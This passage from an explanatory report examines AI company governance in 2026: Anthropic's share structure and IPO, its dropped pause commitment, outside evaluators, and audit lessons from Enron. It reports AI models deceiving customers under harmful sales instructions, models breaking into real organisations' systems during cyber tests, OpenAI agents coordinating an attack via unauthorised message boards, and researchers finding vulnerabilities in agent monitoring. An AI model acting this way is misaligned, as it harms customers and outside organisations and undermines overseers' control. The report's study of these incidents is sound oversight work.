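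Hitzig's prediction has partly come true. OpenAI has relaxed its rules on subjects, advertisers and targeting within a year, mostly in public and as it had said it might. No available evidence shows that it has broken the more important promise about answers. Outsiders could test that promise by asking the same shopping questions on free and paid accounts and checking whether advertisers' products appear more often on the free ones. They would find it much harder to tell whether the prospect of advertising revenue had affected how OpenAI trains the models behind both kinds of account.

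### When a business gives the instructions

Many people use AI models through another company's product, such as a shop's sales chatbot. The shop pays the developer and writes the system prompt, which contains instructions that customers usually don't see. A shopper with diabetes might want to know whether a supplement is safe, while the shop may want to sell the most profitable one. The developer has to decide how far the model should follow the shop's instructions.

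In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested eight models on this conflict. They wrote 32 scenarios about healthcare, finance, law, travel and shopping, in which the products with the highest profit margins could also do the most harm. Each scenario came in five versions. The mildest had no sales goal, and the most extreme contained instructions to treat revenue as "the only metric" and to leave out warnings that might make a buyer hesitate.

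One AI model played the customer and another, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the conversation from 1, if the tested model protected the customer, to 10, if it fully followed the harmful instructions. Petrova and Burden counted scores of 7 or more as catastrophic failures. With no sales goal, the average score was 1.08. The table gives the failure rates they report under the most extreme instructions.

| Model | All five fields | Healthcare | Finance | Travel |
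|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% | 31% | 18% | 8% |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 40% | 28% | 15% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 27% | 39% | 24% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 29% | 37% | 32% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32% | 24% | 38% | 42% |
| Grok 4.1 | 41% | 54% | 45% | 28% |

In one conversation, Gemini 3 Pro told a diabetic customer that a high-sugar supplement was "perfectly safe for your condition". Grok 4.1 told someone on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions and discouraged them from asking a doctor. In a few cases, a model wrote in its reasoning that it ought to refuse, then made the sale anyway.

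The paper's title refers to the finding that none of the models became significantly more careful as the possible harm grew from minor to critical. Five scored significantly worse. The scoring may explain part of this, since a judge could reasonably give the same sales talk a higher harm score for insulin than for a hotel room.

Using Claude Opus 4.5 to judge itself is an obvious weakness. Petrova and Burden checked for favouritism by having GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score 450 conversations from related scenarios, and both scored Claude models higher by a similar margin. Human scores on 100 conversations also correlated closely with Opus 4.5's. The exact failure rates deserve more caution than the ranking. Petrova and Burden give the number of catastrophic conversations as over 350 in one place and 500 in another, and don't report how many times they ran each scenario. All the conversations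 were simulated and in English, and developers have since released newer models.

Sales pressure can't explain every failure either. In one version with no sales goal, the instructions told Mistral Large to put customers' safety first. It still helped a 19-year-old plan a trip to Syria and invent an exchange programme to deceive their parents.

Anthropic depends heavily on business customers, so Claude's result suggests that a developer can sell to businesses without letting them use its model against their own customers. Reputable shops have reason to want this too, because they could be liable for a chatbot that lies about drug interactions. Petrova and Burden think Claude's training probably covered conflicts between businesses and users, but they did not test that explanation.

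*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports an experiment on 12 models instructed to favour sponsored products. A short request from the user removed the bias in every model, except when the sponsored product was harmful. Users would have to know to ask, and they would still depend on the developer's safety training to protect them from harmful products.

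## Anthropic: ownership, safety commitments and the stock market listing

Customers can pressure an AI company by switching to a competitor, but shareholders usually have more power because they elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, under rules designed to keep that power from the buyers. The rules are set out in its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October.

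Former employees told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the company's seven founders had left OpenAI mainly because they felt its leaders did not take safety seriously enough. The founders wanted to raise billions of dollars without giving investors the final say. Some newspaper families have long had the same aim. Lichtenberg (2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*) also finds a precedent in The New York Times, whose controlling family elects most of the directors through a class of shares that the public can't buy.

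### A duty to more than the shareholders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of US company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the company tells investors that it may therefore delay or abandon opportunities, even when doing so hurts investors in the near term. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that the directors' duty to balance these interests could lead some investors to pay less for the stock.

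The duty gives Anthropic's directors a good defence if a shareholder sues them for putting safety ahead of profit, but it will rarely force them to put safety first. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance, so a person harmed by a model cannot sue on that ground. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. If the directors were informed and had no personal interest in the decision, judges will also accept it unless no sensible person would have made it.

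### Who elects the directors

Anthropic has five classes of shares, and only Class A is on sale to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote in total | Yes |
| F | The seven founders, jointly | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
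| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | No |
| N | Google, Amazon and other business partners | Almost nothing | Yes |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created in 2023, is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Since it elects most of the board, the founders' Class F share matters mainly for the remaining directors and for shareholder proposals. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use that share, so any four can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The founders own about 10% of the company in roughly equal parts, so four people with about 6% of the shares can outvote everyone else.

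The Class F share was a late addition. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), by a lawyer who compared the prospectus's seven drafts, reports that the first draft didn't include the share and left control with the trust. The trust kept its majority of board seats when Anthropic added the share, so the founders gained power mostly at the expense of future public shareholders. If the founders can't agree, the share votes in proportion to everyone else's votes. The founders' group has seven members, so a deadlock would usually require somebody to leave or abstain.

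### Who can overrule the trust

The trust cannot directly dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive. It would have to replace enough directors and rely on the new ones to remove him. This would be slow but could work if the trust survived the dispute.

Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It presented this as a precaution, since the trust was an experiment and might go wrong. Under the 2026 structure, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to thezvi. An employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares that person has pledged to charity. The employees with the most Class E votes may therefore care less than others about getting rich, but their chosen charities still receive more if the share price rises.

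The founders are in a similar position. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Amodei held about 245 million Class A shares at the end of September. They were worth $20 billion at the offer price. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which would leave him about $4 billion. This is an unusual sacrifice, and it makes greed a poor explanation of what they do. They still have reason to care about the share price, because someone who wants to fund medical research can do more with $16 billion than with $8 billion.

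The founders' share has no expiry date, but it lapses once enough founders have gone, and the employees' Class E shares lapse with it. The trust would then be the most powerful body in the company. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the board would also split into three groups elected in different years, which makes it harder for an outsider to take over quickly. The split is partly a defence against an authoritarian government getting hold of Anthropic's technology, which the company worries about.

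It is less certain whether the trustees could judge a dispute about safety research. One of the first trustees was Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who now serves on OpenAI's safety committee. The current chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and Anthropic has also appointed Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. The board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has experience of needing a regulator's permission before selling a product. But neither man is an AI researcher, so they will depend heavily on what Anthropic's staff tell them.

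Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having a fully independent committee to nominate directors. The company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee, where she can help choose some of the directors who supervise her.

If a safety team at Anthropic asked for three more months to test a model, investors couldn't vote the founders out for delaying revenue or for refusing the extra tests. The rules protect the founders' judgement, so they protect safety research only as long as the founders want it done. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) makes much the same point about long-term research in general, which the structure may shield from demands for quick returns but leaves under the control of a small group.

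### OpenAI's foundation, and a warning from 2023

OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has appointed the company's directors and can remove them. The foundation received about 26% of the shares, so, unlike Anthropic's trust, it gains financially when the company's value rises. The foundation's safety committee can delay a release, a direct power that Anthropic has not given its trust. But at the time of the reorganisation nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would mostly have been overruling their own decisions.

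In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its formal power to fire Sam Altman, but had to take him back five days later. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes the reversal to pressure from Microsoft, other investors and staff who held valuable equity. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, spent that weekend telling worried investors and clients that the same thing couldn't happen there. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, disagreed. She supported the experiment, but when asked about a possible repeat at Anthropic, she said, "Yes, I think we could" (TheWrap, *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*).

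Hadfield's answer seems better. Google and Amazon have almost no votes at Anthropic, but they supply much of the computing power it needs, and thousands of employees could threaten to leave. They would not need votes to put heavy pressure on directors who had just fired Amodei.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic states in the prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warns shareholders that the trust's and founders' interests may differ from theirs, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic went further in a September draft, warning that decisions might conflict with the company's "short, medium or long-term financial interests".

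In the same draft, Anthropic claimed a culture in which AI capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing". This is true of some safety research, such as a method that stops Claude from deleting a customer's files and so makes it both safer and easier to sell, but not of a study whose result delays a launch for three months. If capability and safety always reinforced each other, the warning about financial interests would be unnecessary.

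Anthropic appears less open to slowing down in the prospectus than Amodei does in some of his statements. In a September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", he called for evaluators inside AI companies and for the industry and governments to coordinate the speed of development. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will accept the evaluators whether or not its competitors do, but will slow down only if they do too. Its business plan also depends on "closing the loop", using AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Many safety researchers regard this as the most dangerous thing an AI company could do, because people might no longer understand or control each new generation of models. thezvi thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

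There is some reason to read the prospectus charitably, since companies write these documents under legal supervision and for people who want to know about revenue. The Legal 500 infers from changes between drafts that the regulator made Anthropic remove boasts, including a claim about "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history". Regulators can check a sales claim against sales figures, but they have no similar way to check whether capability and safety reinforce each other.

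### Could it afford to stop?

Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and the listing brought in about $105 billion more. The company made an operating profit of $1 billion in the second quarter, so it isn't using up that money quickly.

Anthropic's largest fixed cost is computing. thezvi quotes figures showing that it must pay Google $111 billion and Amazon $110 billion "regardless of actual usage". A pause in training would not reduce those bills, but it would waste only part of the spending, because Anthropic could use many of the idle chips to answer customers' requests.

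Losing customers would be more serious. The five largest provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, and some could cut their spending quickly. The third quarter was a mild warning. Revenue grew by 45%, to $16.8 billion, but thezvi still called this poor growth and blamed it partly on models that people liked less than OpenAI's. Anthropic can easily pay for a pause of several months, but it would have trouble explaining one when expectations are this high.

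### The November listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78. The company sold 956 million shares, and the founders sold about 23 million more for about $1.9 billion. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the total, including $26 billion from private sales to selected investors, was more than $107 billion, the most any company has raised by going public.

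The private buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). All of them make chips or memory, or rent out computing power. They gain both as shareholders and as suppliers to the AI industry when Anthropic grows, and would lose in both roles from a long pause. The founders' share prevents these companies from forcing a decision by vote, but they could still offer better terms to a customer that keeps buying.

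Trading began on 19 November. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. That valued the company at about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion including shares it has promised to staff and others but not yet issued, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). By 28 November, Nolan reports, the value had fallen closer to $1 trillion. Part of that apparent fall may come from comparing a figure that includes unissued shares with one that doesn't, since the issued shares alone were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price.

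Investors paid more than Anthropic had first asked, even though they had read pages of warnings about catastrophe and the company's structure gave them almost no control. The price might have been higher without the warnings and the limits on control. But the result is hard to reconcile with the view that a company must give investors control to raise large sums.

The harder test of Anthropic's safety commitments will come with quarterly results. Most existing shareholders must wait 180 days before they can sell all their shares, but they can sell some earlier, and the larger early portions are tied to earnings announcements. The founders can sell a portion after the results for the first quarter of 2027. An alarming safety finding that spring would come while thousands of employees were deciding when to sell.

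### The promise to pause

Anthropic's ownership rules determine who makes its safety decisions. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was supposed to settle some of those decisions in advance.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set danger levels modelled on those for laboratories that handle germs. If tests showed that a model had reached a new level, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place, and it promised to pause training if it could not provide them. In May 2025 it applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training to make a biological weapon. The company added filters for dangerous questions and better protection against theft of the model. Because these safeguards were ready, the promise to pause was not tested.

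Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would now consider a delay only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set goals for its safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models.

Jared Kaplan, the co-founder who had warned Evan Hubinger about hidden goals in 2023, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. It also said that tests had turned out to be too imprecise to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold, and that no company could provide the strongest safeguards by itself, particularly security good enough to keep out the most capable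 governments.

The argument about competitors is serious. If Anthropic paused for a year and its customers moved to a developer with weaker safeguards, the world could well be more dangerous afterwards. The argument about imprecise tests is weaker, because a developer that can't tell whether its model is dangerous has a reason to be more careful. Imprecise tests justify replacing the thresholds, but not dropping the commitment to pause.

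Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, welcomed the emphasis on public reporting but told TIME that the change was more evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He also worried that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. OpenAI's "extremely high bar" also lacks a firm threshold, so outsiders have the same difficulty with it.

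The condition about a lead also makes a pause unlikely in practice. In late October thezvi thought Claude Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available, but expected that OpenAI's next release might change that. OpenAI launched it on 17 November, eight weeks after Opus 5.5. Anthropic's managers decide whether the company has a significant lead, and when leads last only weeks, they will seldom be sure that it does.

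The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first announce the change and conclude that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Anthropic and OpenAI can now each cite the other as a reason to do less, even if both act in good faith. This is a strong argument for rules that bind both companies.

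### What Anthropic paused anyway

Five months after dropping the promise, Anthropic stopped some of its work. At the end of July 2026, it disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to attack practice targets, but an error in the test setup let them reach the internet. The earliest incident happened in April.

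On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (simulated workplaces in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. It also moved staff to security work. This is all according to the company itself.

These decisions count in Anthropic's favour. Version 3.0 did not require Anthropic to stop anything, and the company had no obvious lead over OpenAI at the time. A company that cared only about growth would have fixed the settings and carried on. But the pause covered only selected environments, not all training of new models, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after announcing it, so customers may not have noticed any interruption.

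Halting the evaluations also set back safety work, because Anthropic learned less about its models' ability to break into computers while the tests were off. Moving staff can have a similar effect. If a researcher who studies deception in models spends two months securing test networks, the networks improve but the deception research is delayed. Both choices may have been right in August 2026, but they show how an accident can determine what a safety team works on. The people who dealt with it could not work on a slower or less visible problem at the same time.

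Anthropic, like OpenAI, stopped after its models had harmed outsiders. It is hard to know whether either company would have stopped because of an internal warning that the networks were badly set up.

### The race to the top

Anthropic justifies building dangerous technology by appealing to what it calls a race to the top. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants "to make safety something on which AI companies compete".

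The argument begins with the claim that other companies will build very powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does. If so, a cautious developer that stays out gives up its influence without preventing this. A developer at the frontier can study the most capable models before anyone else has them and hire researchers who would otherwise improve a rival's products. Governments will also listen to it because it knows what the technology can do. Above all, it can show that safeguards don't ruin a business. Competitors who once called a safeguard impractical then have to explain to customers and staff why they haven't adopted it.

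Some of this has happened. Within eight months of the first Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks with a similar design. After Amodei's September essay, Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators. Claude also had a failure rate of zero in Petrova and Burden's test of harmful sales instructions, which suggests that a commercially successful model can refuse to cheat customers. A company that stayed out of the market would struggle to set any of these examples.

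But an extra competitor also makes everyone hurry. Suppose Anthropic's example makes every developer's models 10% less dangerous, while the added competition makes them 15% more dangerous by shortening tests and bringing releases forward. The danger then rises by 3.5%, because 0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035. With a 10% benefit, Anthropic does good overall only if the added competition increases the danger by less than about 11%. Nobody has measured either number, so people who agree about almost everything else in AI safety can still disagree about whether Anthropic should exist.

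The change to the Responsible Scaling Policy is awkward for the company's side of this dispute. Competitors copied the idea of a framework, which takes little effort, but Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause partly because they would not pause too. The race to the top worked for commitments that required a few engineers or caused a developer some embarrassment, but not for the one that could have put Anthropic behind its competitors.

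### Former allies

People who worry about AI used to be among Anthropic's closest allies and made up most of its early employees, but some now consider the company a threat. Steven Adler used to work on safety at OpenAI and later helped to found Guidelight AI Standards, a group that writes safety standards for AI developers. He told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He said many researchers he knew thought it "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

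That is a startling claim about the developer with the strongest reputation for caution, but it follows from a view that many of these researchers hold. If the greatest danger comes from AI that builds better AI, the company closest to building such AI is the most dangerous, however careful its staff are. Anthropic says that Claude already leads about a quarter of its AI research and development. Adler was relaying other people's opinions and gave no numbers, so his remark doesn't show how common those opinions are. He also sets standards for companies that might prefer to set their own.

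On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, demanding a ban on AI that autonomously builds more powerful AI. Daniela Amodei was telling an audience at Nasdaq in New York that a "safety-first" culture set the company apart. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep that culture as it grew to more than 5,000 staff.

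Anthropic's first few dozen employees joined a risky venture because they were worried about AI. People who joined in 2026 may have been just as worried, but they also had an offer from one of the world's most valuable companies. Even if Anthropic kept every one of its safety researchers, they could become a smaller share of the people present when managers discuss a launch.

### Two resignations

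Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, published his resignation letter on 9 February 2026. He wrote that "the world is in peril", not only from AI and biological weapons but from a series of connected crises. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself, in society at large and at Anthropic, where he said people constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He planned to return to Britain and perhaps study poetry.

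Sharma's letter named no decision that he thought wrong and no result that Anthropic had suppressed, and he was proud of his work there. Many readers still took it as an accusation against the company. The letter also didn't mention Anthropic's promise to pause, which the company dropped two weeks later.

In January he and his colleagues had published a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which looked for signs that the model was distorting people's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe problem, a distorted view of reality, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Users tended to rate potentially harmful conversations more favourably than others. Anthropic published these unwelcome findings about everyday use of its own product, which AI companies seldom do.

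Jacob Coxon was far more direct when he resigned that September. He warned that AI could kill everyone, and left before his equity had vested. On listing day he spoke to the protesters outside Anthropic's office. He argued that the company was reckless to keep developing advanced AI at all, so better tests or publication rules would not have addressed his complaint.

Giving up a large sum is good evidence that a person is sincere, but not that he is right about the danger, since people have also given up fortunes for mistaken beliefs. Coxon knew things about Anthropic's models that outsiders don't, but so did the thousands of colleagues who stayed. Some of them presumably disagreed with him, and others may have agreed but needed the salary or thought they could do more good inside. Anyone who counts departures against a company should also count arrivals in its favour, such as those of Jan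 Leike and John Schulman, who moved to Anthropic from OpenAI in 2024.

A resignation is most useful when it includes a claim others can check, as Leike's complaint about computing power did. Neither Sharma's letter nor Coxon's warning gave outsiders a comparable fact to check. Both men may have had such facts and kept them confidential, as former employees usually must. Anthropic said in 2024 that it would not enforce old non-disparagement agreements against former staff who wanted to raise safety concerns, but that didn't allow them to reveal its secrets.

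Public resignations are also a small and unrepresentative sample. If Anthropic had 300 safety researchers and a tenth of them left each year, most of those 30 would leave quietly, for ordinary reasons such as a better job or a new baby. Anthropic could publish how many of its safety staff leave each year and have someone outside the company ask the leavers why.

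## Outside evaluators and auditors

Outside evaluators have less to lose than employees, who may lose their jobs and equity if they reveal that their company's model is dangerous. Readers also have more reason to believe an outsider's favorable findings. But outsiders usually see only what the company agrees to show them. OpenAI's handling of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how much an outside review can find with such limited access.

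### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July that METR and Redwood Research would assess how its agents had behaved, and that the assessment would inform its own report. The two nonprofits wrote a joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood did the work at OpenAI's offices.

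The reviewers had planned to stay for two days. After their drafts pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in all. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third, OpenAI gave them 1,196, found by a simple search for agents that had used the message board where the attack was organised. If they had left after two days, they would have described the incident from a much smaller sample that the company had chosen. OpenAI deserves credit for sharing more, but the reviewers had no right to the additional transcripts.

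On 28 July, the day before the agreement, METR published its own list of what such an investigation requires. The requirements in the table are from The Decoder's summary.

| What METR said investigators need | What the reviewers got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5% of the agents, but not the internal model behind nearly all the rest |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 in total, most with small parts missing |
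| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Nothing, since the agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training |

OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the internal model, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. That is a sensible precaution after a break-in, but it meant the reviewers couldn't test whether the model would do the same thing in other circumstances.

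OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agreement excluded both, along with the company's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes. The reviewers' report therefore contains a lot about the agents and very little about OpenAI. Fortune (2026) asked why the company hadn't stopped the test when it discovered the message board, the kind of question the reviewers had agreed not to investigate. The reviewers also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, so they couldn't check its claims.

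Many of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the reviewers gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Those agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The reviewers noticed no lies from them but weren't confident they would have caught any. The reviewers said they couldn't have done the work in the time available without this help.

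### Who could change the report

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 worth of free credits for the company's models. The credits covered the analysis rather than salaries, so they probably gave the reviewers little reason to please OpenAI.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotes from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. In return, the reviewers could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that they were unable to describe. They wrote that it had not, except where they noted otherwise. These terms were better than those of two months earlier, in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR (2026) published about its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

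OpenAI also commented on the August report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the reviewers made some changes. METR acknowledges in a footnote that it relies on good relationships with companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says this "impacted judgment calls" about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. The footnote is good evidence that needing a company's permission can influence an outsider, much as needing a salary can influence an employee.

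### Embedded evaluators

Outside testers have usually examined a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access like an employee's, and can follow a model through training. Apollo markets itself as such an evaluator, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound because the model behind most of the attack was never intended for release.

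Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture (the design of the model).

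Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can demand redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators published. The evaluators therefore seem to have gained something by negotiating, or perhaps because the dispute was reported.

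Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that banks don't choose their examiners.

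Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consulting company Accenture, which is harder to call independent. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's fees, while a small nonprofit might not survive that loss. But Accenture gains when businesses adopt Claude, so a damning report would hurt its sales.

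OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November, and ITPro describes their assignments. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Its job is therefore closer to consulting than auditing, although it will also publish findings.

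Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of groups but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI's terms differ most clearly from Anthropic's in how freely assessors can talk to staff. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. OpenAI's assessors may have substantive conversations only with staff the company has approved in advance, and can't use its internal messaging system, according to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, a weak source that relays reporting by the US broadcaster NPR. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that the industry has no established standards yet.

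An approved list would be a serious handicap. At Boeing and Babcock & Wilcox, the important warnings came from engineers whom managers had ignored, and managers are unlikely to put such people on a list. Unapproved contact also looks riskier since OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had both been in touch with an outside reviewer.

Outsiders have already found problems that the companies' staff had missed. One METR employee and one from Redwood spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities, as METR reported on 22 October. A similar test at Anthropic in March also found some. Companies have good reason to want these tests, because they can fix a faulty monitor without delaying a product. Evaluators will find it harder to get a hearing when they conclude that a launch should wait. Apollo Research's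 *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions. The rights Anthropic has described cover only access and publication, so METR can criticise a launch but can't stop one.

### From promises to law

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, the companies also pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, and its wording is loose enough to cover both METR's arrangement at Anthropic and a paid consultant with a narrow assignment. OpenAI cites the accord as a reason for its November agreements, so the accord may already have had some effect.

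Illinois has put audit requirements for frontier developers into a state law, SB 315. A company that falls behind its competitors can abandon a pledge, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, more easily than it can get out of a legal requirement. But the quality of a compulsory audit still depends a lot on who chooses the auditor, who pays and who checks the auditor's work, and accountants have a long record of problems with all three.

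### Arthur Andersen and Enron

US law has required listed companies to publish audited accounts since the 1930s. The company being audited pays the auditor, as the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Andersen's staff were embedded at Enron, with permanent offices in its Houston headquarters.

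In February 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, given how aggressive its accounting was. They noted that annual fees might reach $100 million and decided to stay. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, had objected to several of Enron's methods. Richard Causey, an Enron executive and former Andersen auditor, complained about him, and in March Andersen removed Bass from any role in the account.

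That November Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by almost $600 million over four years, and in December it went bankrupt. Andersen employees had shredded large numbers of Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, which ended its work auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty, but by then most of the firm's 85,000 employees had left.

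Economists had often argued that an auditor would protect its reputation because nobody would pay for the opinion of a firm known to be dishonest. Andersen did collapse after losing its reputation, as this theory predicted. But the partners who worked on Enron's account benefited from its fees every year, while the damage to Andersen's reputation was uncertain and would be shared by the whole firm.

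Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bans auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. Independent directors, not managers, must hire the auditor, and the partner in charge must change every five years. Members of the audit team must wait a year after working on the audit before they can become the client's chief financial officer or take a similar post. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audits and can punish auditors.

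Audited companies still pay their own auditors. In its 2023 inspections, the board found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits it examined, and in 39% the following year. The board deliberately picks some of the riskier audits, and thin evidence doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. Even so, the figures are high for a profession with a century of practice, detailed standards and a regulator. Under the accountants' rules, Accenture's joint business with Anthropic would probably disqualify it from auditing Anthropic.

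### The Gujarat experiment

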